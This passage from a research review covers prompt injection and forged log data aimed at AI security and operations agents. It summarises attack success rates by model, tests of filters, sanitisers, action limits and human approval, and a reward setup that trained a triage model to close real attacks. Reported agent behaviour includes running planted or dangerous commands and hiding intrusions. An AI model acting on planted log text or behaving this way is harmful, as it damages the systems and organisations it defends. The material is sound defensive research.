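The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials. The success rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1, which more often identified the log entries as nonsensical. The attack still succeeded against Flash running on GPT-4.1 82% of the time. It also worked in 11 of 15 further trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert.

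Attacks succeeded 82% of the time against the hotel service, the hardest target, compared with 97% against the social network. In the hotel service, the attacker could influence only the record of requested web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses accidentally provided some protection by garbling the attacker's text.

To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard override phrases in one of the easiest configurations for the attacker. None worked. In about 54% of these runs, the agent identified the text as hostile and suggested countermeasures. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's result for blunt orders, although the models and tasks differed.

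A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. Another language model judged this, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore a rate of harmful proposals, which a person who had to approve each repair could reject. But the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. The researchers did not test whether reviewers would believe the diagnosis.

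### Commands planted in cloud logs

Shah's LogJack tests whether a model will run a command because it appears in a log. The test set has 42 records stored in Amazon's cloud. In 32 of them, an error report or similar text recommends a harmful command, such as one that widens somebody's permissions, copies data out or runs the attacker's code. The other ten are harmless.

Shah gave eight models the role of a cloud debugging assistant with tools for reading logs and running commands. Each model saw each record five times under each of three sets of instructions. Under the standard set, the model could investigate and fix problems. Under the second, it was told to report its findings without executing fixes, and under the third, to execute fixes directly. The table covers the first two sets. Its "harmful records" are the 32 with a planted command, and its "harmless records" are the other ten.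 Under each set of instructions, each model had 160 trials on harmful records and 50 on harmless ones.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command, harmful records | Ran any dangerous command, harmless records | Ran the planted command after being told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
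| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The range is so wide that the choice of model may matter more than any other design decision. Buyers can't judge a model by its maker, since Anthropic's two models differed.

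As in the other studies, plausible text worked better than obvious text. GPT-4o resisted a record containing a blunt override in all five trials, but it ran the command in all five trials of a record that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the log documented the solution.

The instruction not to execute fixes reduced seven of the eight models to 2% or less. It is easy to add and worth using for a model that only needs to investigate, but it works only if the model obeys, and Llama often did not. Removing the tool that runs commands would have the same effect even if the model disobeyed. Neither option suits a defender that has to execute fixes itself.

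### Damage without any attacker

The harmless records contained realistic errors but no planted commands. Some were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, including the steps they had taken. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials on these records. Shah attributes this to some models treating operational text as instructions, while others treat it as information. A model that treats it as instructions might repeat last month's emergency repair on a system that no longer needs it.

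Shah counted a command as dangerous if it matched a pattern, without checking how accurate the patterns were, and a matching command may sometimes be the right repair. The 44% therefore doesn't measure actual damage. Still, a model that changes permissions or deletes things in nearly half of harmless cases is a risk to its owner even without an attack.

Claude Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records (18%) than on harmful ones (15.6%), so the planted text doesn't seem to have made it more likely to do something dangerous, though it did affect which commands the model chose. Claude Sonnet never ran dangerous commands on harmless records but did on harmful ones (19.4%), so something in the harmful records probably influenced it, even though it never copied the planted command.

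*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a project that rebuilt reported accidents and attacks involving AI agents, then ran each with and without the suspected cause. Five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the cause present, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The agents were not network defenders, but the results show that recent models can still do serious damage in some circumstances.

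A language model can also hide attacks when no attacker is manipulating it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional detectors produced alerts, and a language model decided which ones analysts should see. In one two-day run, Google's Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

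Canale then measured what happened when the model's verdicts triggered containment automatically. The system contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, with six human reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. The automatic system took 16 containment actions a day, two of which hit harmless activity that resembled an attack.

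That error rate, about 12%, would probably be much higher in a real company. The simulation contained dozens of attacks a day. If a real company had one attack a week and the same two wrong actions a day, nearly every containment action would hit something harmless.

Training can increase the number of attacks a model hides. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts, first on correct examples and then by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm to a person earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it earns (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it to a person earns 0.5p. Closing is the better choice when

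1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had never seen before reinforcement learning, and between 43% and 86% afterwards, across six training runs. Canale suggests that the reward caused this increase but could not test this directly. A larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

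### Recognising planted text and resisting it

Shah concludes that detecting planted text and resisting it are separate abilities, so a model that recognises the text is not necessarily safe from it. In Shah's standard tests, Claude Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. Claude Opus flagged it in 128 and ran a dangerous command in 25.

These totals support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Sonnet failed to flag the text in 45 trials, so the 31 dangerous trials could all have been among them. Likewise, Opus failed to flag the text in 32 trials, and 25 of its trials were dangerous. Without a count of the dangerous trials in which the model flagged the text, the totals are compatible with models that always behaved safely once they had noticed it.

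Another of Shah's observations is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to. But the model still ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system, as the attacker wanted. Shah doesn't report how often this happened.

Many owners would add a separate filter that looks for planted instructions before or after the model reads them. Shah ran several such filters alongside the tests and recorded what they flagged, without letting them block anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 harmful records, the most obvious one. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter could not catch any because it did not inspect text returned by the agent's tools.

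The filters did flag the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. This is probably because makers train such filters on direct orders to a model, while timestamps, service names and error codes make the text look like ordinary operational advice. Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with a different set of attacks. Microsoft's and Meta's filters missed every one, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but that is easy to achieve with a filter that flags almost nothing.

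Filters can detect attacks more easily in the agent's commands than in the logs, because a command to widen permissions looks much the same whatever prompted it. Shah found that filters that inspect commands caught some attacks.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. Pasquini and colleagues first published their work in August 2025, and Shah ran the LogJack tests in April 2026. Pandey and Bhujang's results show how quickly such findings can go out of date. They also built a simple simulated analyst based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that blunt overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an unprotected classifier, but they hid none from the real model.

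The problem may persist because makers have mainly trained models to resist instructions, and attackers can plant facts instead. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. The attacker adds characters that imitate the format of the data, so that the model mistakes the attacker's words for information recorded by a trusted system. An email might, for example, appear to contain a second email from somebody else. A conventional program would not make this mistake because it follows the format exactly, but a language model only estimates where one item ends and the next begins.

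Choi and colleagues tested planted instructions and forged data on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which handled tasks such as email, banking and travel booking. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. In simpler tests of reading structured records, attacks succeeded between 31% and 43% of the time against each of the six models they tried.

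This is close to the forged structure that spoiled most of the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, and it worked on a much newer model. It might matter even more to a defender that acts on what it reads. A log entry contains facts that the system recorded, such as the source of a connection, next to words that the outsider chose. If an attacker could make the model misread the source, the model might block an innocent server, as spoofing makes simpler defenders do. Choi and colleagues did not test security logs, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

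Canale's tests of Gemini 4 are the most recent on security alerts. Fixed text that told the model to close an alert failed in every case. Canale then used another language model as an adaptive attacker, which wrote text, checked whether Gemini closed the alert, and tried again. The successful texts were cover stories that gave a plausible but false business reason for the suspicious activity. They contained no instructions, so telling the model to treat log text purely as data offered no protection.

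Gemini 4 closed 4 of the 28 attack cases before the attacker had added anything. It closed about four (17%) of the other 24 after the first cover story and no more after up to three further attempts. An older and smaller Gemini model closed 22% of its remaining cases after one attempt and 56% within eight. The newer model seems to resist repeated attempts much better than it resists a good first one, though the numbers are small.

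The attacker in this experiment got more feedback than a real one usually would, since an outsider can rarely see whether a security system has closed an alert. The older model's 56% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in practice. The feedback matters less for Gemini 4, because all of the successes came on the first attempt, before the attacker had received any.

Canale also tried the attacker on a fuller system, in which the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts. The attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 closed the alert in two cases, but each attack had also set off another alert that the attacker could not influence.

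### Removing outsiders' words from the logs

Since neither models nor filters reliably detect planted text, Pasquini and colleagues proposed removing it before the agent reads the log. Their sanitiser, AIOpsShield, relies on software writing most log entries in a fixed pattern, with gaps for details such as a name or an address.

Before the agent goes into service, the owner runs the attack's search program against the application, using a harmless marker word instead of an attack. Any log entry that contains the marker includes text that outsiders can control. A language model then writes a template for each such entry, and the owner can check the templates by hand. The social network needed 84 templates, the hotel service 12 and the shop 132.

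The sanitiser replaces whatever an outsider wrote with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The same words always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Staff can read the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with the sanitiser in place, none succeeded. They also ran an agent on 12 repair tasks without any attack, three times each with the sanitiser and three times each without it. The agent completed 17 of 36 runs with the sanitiser and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the test was narrow. All 12 tasks involved one of two kinds of fault, and the agent failed five of them in every run, so those five could not show whether the sanitiser made it perform worse.

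The sanitiser protects only the entries that the owner's search has found. A software update might add new ones, and some entries may be too irregular for a template. The sanitiser also doesn't protect against text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a compromised tool. The owner has an advantage in the search, though, because they can read the application's source code and the attacker often can't.

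Replacing strangers' text with a label causes a more serious difficulty in security work. A defender often needs that text to recognise an attack, whereas an operations agent can usually repair a fault without it. An attempt to manipulate a database, for example, may look like any other request except for its text, so the label would remove the evidence along with the planted message. An owner might instead have conventional detectors examine the original text and pass only their verdicts to the model, but the model would then lose some of the context that made it worth using. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security operations agents too, but they tested neither the attack nor the sanitiser on them.

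Choi and colleagues found that this kind of cleaning can reduce accuracy when a task depends on outsiders' text. Stripping out the characters that attackers use to forge structure cut the attacks' success rate on structured records to 3% or less. It also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because legitimate web addresses and file names contain the same characters.

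### Simulated tools and synthetic logs

None of these studies tested an agent on a working company's systems. LogJack intercepted every command and ended the conversation after the first dangerous one, so it did not test how a model would respond to the consequences of its commands. A real agent might notice a fault and reverse it, or make things worse while trying to. Shah's tools also accepted any command. Many products allow much less, so Shah regards the results as an upper limit on the harm.

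Log collection systems shorten long entries, convert them to a common format and discard some fields, any of which might destroy text an attacker has planted. Pandey and Bhujang generated their entries from templates and did not put them through these steps. Pasquini and colleagues ran real software that produced its own logs, and the share of requests that left usable text ranged from about 5% for the shop to 75% for the social network. The attack on the shop still succeeded in 92% of trials, because the attacker could send many requests and needed the agent to read only one of the results.

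The volume of events could be a greater obstacle in a large organisation. In Canale's simulation, the detectors reduced some 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts, and the model saw at most 25 events with each alert. Planted text therefore had no effect unless it was in one of those events. An attacker who wants to hide an attack can easily get text into them, since the attack itself sets off the alert, but this may be harder for an attacker who wants the defender to act against some other machine.

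*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, addresses this gap. Seymour traced which text written by outsiders survives collection into a production log system, then tested whether that text reached and steered the agents that read from the system. The abstract lists several possible results, namely suppressed detections, decoy investigations, tool calls directed by the attacker, and an agent unable to reach any conclusion. It says the work separates realistic effects from theoretical ones, but gives no figures.

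Most of the harmful actions in the other studies, such as installing malicious software or widening permissions, would let an attacker in. None of the experiments in this section planted text to make a defender isolate a healthy server or disable an innocent user's account. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that planted log text could cause self-inflicted denial of service, an outage caused by the defender's own actions, and proposes a design to limit it. An agent that will install software because of a recommendation in a log might well block an address for the same reason. Researchers could test this with LogJack's method by replacing the planted commands with containment actions and counting how many healthy machines each model tries to cut off.

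## Controlled tests of protections

An owner can protect an automated defender by changing what it reads, how it decides, what it may do, or how quickly staff can undo its actions. Most published tests address the first of these by measuring whether planted text misleads a language model. Hardly any measure whether a protection keeps the defender from disconnecting a healthy machine.

### A model with a fixed list of actions

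*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a prototype that restricts the text a language-model defender receives and the actions it can take. Its designers assume the attacker controls at least one log.

The model can choose to block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prewritten script. It names the target but never writes the command. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, such as a valid address for a block order. The software then inserts the target into a ready-made command and scans the result for forbidden programs and for characters that could add a second command.

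One filter screens each message before the model reads it, and another screens the reply for private data. Both filters work by calling a language model. The designers tested the input filter on 200 hostile texts disguised as log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines.

| Configuration | Hostile texts detected | Harmless lines flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without filters | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
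| Model with filters | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| The same, after a simple check for disguised characters and encodings | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| A small model first, with the filters used only on what it flags | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

The filters are slow because a harmless message has to pass through three model calls in a row. The designers consider this acceptable for a response that takes minutes anyway, but not for something like approving a login. Putting a small model in front removed the delay, but also most of the benefit.

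The filter would probably do worse than 94.5% against a capable attacker. The hostile texts in the test came from public collections of requests meant to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Such requests look out of place in a log, unlike the plausible text that the commercial filters in Shah's LogJack tests almost always missed. The filter also creates a new risk, because the main model never receives a blocked alert. An attacker could therefore plant an obvious instruction to keep an attack from being analysed. An owner can prevent this by sending every blocked alert to a person.

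The designers also ran the system live on 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct orders to block an address being used to guess passwords. One was an order to stop a process, but it named the wrong kind of target, and the format check would have rejected it. In the other four, the model should have disabled a misused account but proposed blocking the attacker's address, which stood out most in the log. The system carried out none of the 41 because the designers had set it to wait for a person to approve each action.

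The designers count those four orders as contained because blocking an address is on the list. The address did belong to the attacker in this test, but a model that tends to block the most prominent address might block an innocent one if a forger made it prominent.

### Valid orders against the wrong target

If forged packets led the model to order a block on the company's own name server, the order would pass every check, because blocking is a permitted action, the address is valid, and the finished command contains nothing suspicious. The checks control only the form of an order, although the designers present them as their answer to attacks that turn the defender on an innocent machine. The paper describes no allowlist and no check on who owns the target.

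An allowlist would stop this order if it included the name server. Checking an order against the list is exact and almost instant, and it works however the attacker fooled the model. But the list must be kept up to date, because it may omit a server that the company started using last week.

An ownership check could cover some of those omissions by checking the target against current records. These might show that the address belongs to the company, that a supplier runs it, or that every office computer uses it for lookups. A match would not have to prevent the block, because intruders do take over important machines, but it could require a person to decide. The check would not help a customer whose home IP address isn't in any inventory.

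A cap limits the damage when both of these fail, as in the earlier worked example, where it cut the worst loss from 50,000 to 1,000. The constrained-action system has a ceiling on actions per cycle and a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. The designers did not measure either, and a patient forger could get around both. For example, a ceiling of five actions a minute still allows 300 an hour, and a forger who names a different machine each time never triggers the waiting period. A daily limit on blocking vital machines would be much tighter.

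*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a similar system that also requires the target to appear in the telemetry the model has read. In 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack, the system correctly blocked the attacker's server 13 times, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In four trials, the model failed to produce a report in the required format, so the software took no action and the attack ran to completion. In the remaining trial, the model wrongly decided that there was no malware.

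The extra check protects against a model that invents a target, but not against forged input, because forged packets put the victim's address into the telemetry. Barbieri and colleagues also applied the check only to recorded data, after each run.

In one of their trials, the same external address hosted both the attacker's control channel and the company's monitoring service, on different ports. The system blocked only the attacker's port, so monitoring continued. Every trial contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the system would block something harmless. Barbieri and colleagues say the system still lacks exceptions for particular machines, time-limited blocks and review by several people.

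### What the defender reads

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, proposed replacing text logs with records designed for software agents. Each record holds a fact in fixed fields, for example that a service changed from "available" to "degraded". Free text, including error messages and anything an outsider typed, goes into separate storage. The agent sees only a reference to this text and has to request the text itself.

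The researchers planted 50 hostile instructions in web requests and error reports, and replayed them against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent followed the instructions and wrongly cleared the incident in 39 of 50 trials with ordinary text logs, and in 31 of 50 with a common structured format. With the new records, the agent never did so in 50 trials under either of two configurations. GPT-4o gave similar results.

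Zero successes in 50 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%, because at that rate all 50 would still fail about 5% of the time. Pooling the two configurations would not make the evidence much stronger, because both were tested on the same 50 texts.

The result is also better evidence for keeping text away from the model than for making it safe to read. In 48 of the 50 trials, the agent diagnosed the fault without opening the stored text. In the other two, it opened text marked as untrusted and did not obey it. Two trials are almost no evidence that marking works, since a marking that failed three times in four would still work in both trials about 6% of the time. But a security defender often needs to read such text, which is also the difficulty with Pasquini and colleagues' sanitiser.

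A second experiment is more relevant to wrong containment. He and Yu asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was in trouble. The agents blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time with ordinary logs and never with the new records. The records are numbered in sequence, so the system can confirm that none are missing before it reports that nothing happened. In 30 further trials, the researchers deliberately dropped data, and the system reported the gap every time. An agent that can tell a quiet service from a missing log has less reason to isolate a working machine.

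Each source also signs its records cryptographically, which proves who recorded an event and that nobody has altered the record since, but not what the event means. Suppose a router receives six forged packets that carry a name server's return address, and it accurately records them and signs the record. The signature is valid and the record is true, but the conclusion that the name server is scanning the network is false. Signatures also give no protection if an intruder controls the machine recording the events, a case that He and Yu exclude. They do not, however, let an agent's conclusions alone authorise an automatic repair.

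#### Comparing independent sources

One way to test what a record means is to compare it with another source. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose comparing metrics, logs and traces (records that follow a single request through several services). Software would convert each source into comparable features and calculate how far they disagree. If the disagreement exceeded a set limit, the software would ask for confirmation or restrict the agent's actions.

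In the example of the six packets, the name server's own traffic counts would show no scan. The company can make that comparison if it runs the server, but not if the server belongs to Google. The check is also weak against staged activity, because an intruder who actually scans the network from a hijacked machine will leave matching evidence in every source.

Bilal and colleagues propose the check but do not test it, and they warn that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. Also, if disagreement between sensors makes the defender more cautious, an attacker could create disagreement to stop it from responding to a real attack.

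#### Treating telemetry as untrusted

Some investigation systems are designed on the assumption that an attacker wrote part of the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* separates the fields that a cloud provider determines, such as the time, source address and access key, from those that the visitor supplies, such as a file name. It groups events into sessions using only the provider's fields, so an attacker cannot control the grouping by choosing particular names. Each of the agent's tools also has only the permissions it needs.

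The designers specified further steps, such as limiting the length of visitors' text and marking it as data, but had not built them. They completely reconstructed nine of ten scripted intrusions, although they scored the results themselves and none of the scripts included planted text. Even a provider's field can mislead, because if a thief uses a stolen key from inside the company's network, the log will correctly show the company's own account and address.

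In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), a language model sees a few sample lines and writes a program that searches the whole log, so most of the log never reaches the model. Planted text can still affect the program if it appears in the sample. To prevent a bad program, the paper suggests removing suspicious text from the sample, having a person review the program, and generating it several times to see whether the results agree. It also suggests running the program in isolation to limit the damage a bad one could do.

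### How the defender decides

A second review of an alert helps only if it is reasonably independent of the first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language models that had to gather evidence before judging an alert. Asking a model to review its own work in the same conversation sometimes introduced new errors. A separate judge, which required stronger evidence before closing an alert, helped cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%.

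That judge guards against closing real alerts too easily, whereas a forger wants the defender to accept a false one. The reported scores imply that about 5% of the alerts it called attacks were harmless, but the test included no forged alerts. An owner worried about wrong blocks could reverse the judge's role and have it apply the stricter threshold described earlier for vital machines.

Randomised and changing defences are meant to make the results of probing less useful to an attacker. *SAGE* (2025), which chooses a defence for each piece of traffic, reported finding no earlier work on changing defences for machine-learning intrusion detectors under attack. Most of the evidence since then comes from related problems.

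The closest test to forged input is *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), which simulated a power grid. The attacker forged measurements, and the owner kept changing the grid's settings so that forgeries based on old knowledge would no longer be convincing. Detection declined as the attacker collected more past measurements. It declined fastest when the owner chose each change by weighing costs and benefits, and stayed substantially higher when the owner chose at random. An attacker can more easily learn a rule that always picks the best option, so it may be worth accepting somewhat worse choices.

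Two other experiments give mixed support. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the routes that traffic took through a small network. Frequent changes reduced attackers' success rates to 4–20% and lengthened attacks to 160–311 seconds. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), the attacker practised on substitute models instead of the real detector. A protection that combined evidence by a Bayesian rule raised average detection from 49–64% to 60–70%, depending on the detector, but it lowered detection from 50% to 39% in one of the 16 pairings of detector and substitute.

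These tests measure how often an attack succeeds or goes undetected, but not how many probes an attacker needs to find a blocking threshold. The estimate of roughly 300 probes against strong randomisation is therefore still theoretical.

### Human approval

In the constrained-action test, a person had to approve every harmful order from the model before it took effect. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees and how many requests they receive.

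In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions in office tasks. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated rules.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
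| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. For a network defender, the equivalent would be to replace "Block this address?" with a statement that the block will cut off the server all staff use to reach websites. The volunteers were not security analysts. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than they would be on a shift where almost every request was harmless.

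In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft researcher Bono (2025) ran a randomised trial with 167 professional analysts who sorted suspicious emails, some with verdicts from Microsoft's own AI agent. Bono inserted wrong verdicts to test whether analysts would catch them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% agreed, while 48% of analysts working without the agent made the same mistake.

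The second difference is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not approve accusations without scrutiny. But each analyst saw only one false accusation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even without that effect, an approver who upholds half of all false accusations offers little protection against a forger.

The scoring helps to explain why the analysts agreed so often. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. By the earlier formula, calling an email malicious earns more points on average whenever the probability that it is malicious is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. Bono chose these points because missed attacks are usually worse than false alarms. An organisation that rewards its analysts this way can expect them to approve many wrong blocks, and may need a different standard for vital servers.

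#### Approval by habit

Analysts tend to trust an AI assistant more as they gain experience with it. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first checked every suggestion from an AI assistant, and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. This saves time while the assistant is accurate, but analysts will check a forged alert less carefully after months of good performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A form that requires a written reason to refuse a block but only one click to approve it would therefore encourage analysts to approve blocks they should refuse.

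AI recommendations may affect even experienced staff. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who received a recommendation from an AI system required less evidence before deciding, though their overall accuracy barely changed. Domain expertise did not prevent this. People who instead received help in weighing a hypothesis required about as much evidence as people without AI.

Too many approval requests can make people turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Security work may have the same problem, since the constrained-action test produced 36 separate requests to block one attacker.

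An attacker could create this overload on purpose. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated flooding an imperfect approver with requests. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time with rate limits, one pending request at a time, and a lockout after refusals. In a network defender, however, a lockout that follows several forged alerts could block a request about a real intruder.

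Both the approver and the tiring reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) are simulated. That paper includes one measurement from people, who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so two careful reviewers may well decide differently about the same block. Bilal and colleagues found no study focused on how operators' attention and skill change over long periods of work with such agents.

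### Undoing a mistake

An expiry time limits how long a single wrong block can last. Suppose staff would need four hours to trace an outage caused by one forged alert. If each block expires after ten minutes, the attacker has to send 24 alerts to keep the service down that long. If each alert has a 5% chance of being noticed, staff have about a 71% chance of noticing at least one. Requiring a person to approve the second or third renewal would end the outage sooner. However, a real intruder also regains access when a block expires.

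An expiry time does not help when an action cannot be undone. The constrained-action system can delete files as well as quarantine them, and it can stop a process, losing any unsaved work. An owner could let the software quarantine files by itself but require approval to delete them.

Automatic rollback goes further by reversing an action if an important service fails afterward. Bilal and colleagues recommend applying a change to a small part of the system first. For a block, that could mean starting with one office and checking that its computers can still look up websites. This would quickly reveal a blocked name server, but a real intruder could use the delay to spread through the other offices.

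They also use invented figures to show how to measure rollback. Suppose an owner tests 20 harmful changes and 20 good ones, and the system reverses 18 of the harmful ones and two of the good ones. It has caught 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly reversed 10% of the good ones. The overall rollback rate of 50% would be useless as a score, because a system that reversed changes at random could have the same rate. A fair test should also record how long each recovery takes.

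Rollback also relies on telemetry, which an attacker can try to forge. An intruder who has just lost access might make a service appear to fail so that the defender lifts the block. None of the studies here tested expiry or rollback against someone trying to exploit it.

### Attackers who adapt

A protection that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once the attacker can see the results and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptation raised the highest attack success rate, averaged across several defences, from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model.

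The protections in this section have faced very different levels of challenge.

| Protection | Has it faced an attacker who adapts? |
|---|---|
| Filters for planted text | Yes, though not the constrained-action filter. One widely used detector let 94% of attacks through. |
| Marking text as untrusted | Yes. It let 99% through. |
| Checking a model's output with ordinary code | Yes. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. |
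| Random changes of settings | Partly. The power-grid attacker learned from past measurements. |
| Agent-native telemetry | No. He and Yu replayed 50 fixed texts. |
| Fixed lists of actions | No. |
| Comparison of metrics, traces and logs | No. It has no test results at all. |
| Allowlists, ownership checks, caps, expiry and rollback | No. The case for them rests on reasoning. |
| Human approval | Only in simulations of flooding. |

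The figures for the detector and for marking come from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), which tested them against an attacker who knew how the defences worked. A real outsider would usually know less.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The defence that held was a program that inspected each reply before the user received it. Such a program can look for a known secret without interpreting the attacker's argument, so it can't be persuaded.

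An allowlist only compares a target with a list, so it should be robust for the same reason. No simple comparison can determine whether an alert is true. The results of the 15,000 attacks therefore support using ordinary code to enforce limits on containment actions, but they are not evidence that code can recognise a forged alert.

### One forged alert, layer by layer

Suppose a company moved to a new outside name server last week and has not yet added it to the allowlist. An attacker sends packets forged to look like a port scan from that server. The company's language-model defender has all the protections described above.

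The router signs an accurate record of the packets. Filters for planted text find nothing because the attack contains no text. Comparing sources is inconclusive because the company cannot access the server's own logs. A separate judge would expose the forgery if it checked whether the supposed scanner ever completed a handshake. Otherwise, the evidence looks like an ordinary scan. A random threshold makes little difference because the attacker has sent far more packets than any plausible threshold requires.

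The model orders a block. The action is on the fixed list, and the address is valid and appears in the telemetry. The outdated allowlist lets the order through, and so does the cap, because this is the first block of the day. The ownership check finds that every office computer now uses this address for lookups and sends the order to an analyst. The analyst may well approve the request if it mentions only a port scan, but has a much better reason to refuse if it states that the block will cut the whole company off from most websites.

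If the analyst approves anyway, lookups start failing within seconds. Automatic rollback could restore them as soon as it detects the failures. Without rollback, the outage lasts until the block expires, and the attacker can then send the same packets again.

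## Demonstrations against products in use

The company hit by the forged port scan is invented, so demonstrations against real products are firmer evidence that an attack can work. However, the researchers choose the configuration and the timing, and often act as the employee who starts the software. Their results therefore don't show how often attackers use the same method or how many other customers it would work against.

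### GhostJacking

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, three researchers from Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, presented GhostJacking, a family of indirect prompt injections that reach an AI agent through logs and alerts. The version closest to network defence involved Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for its customers and hosts their DNS records. Those records specify where to find a company's website and where to deliver its email.

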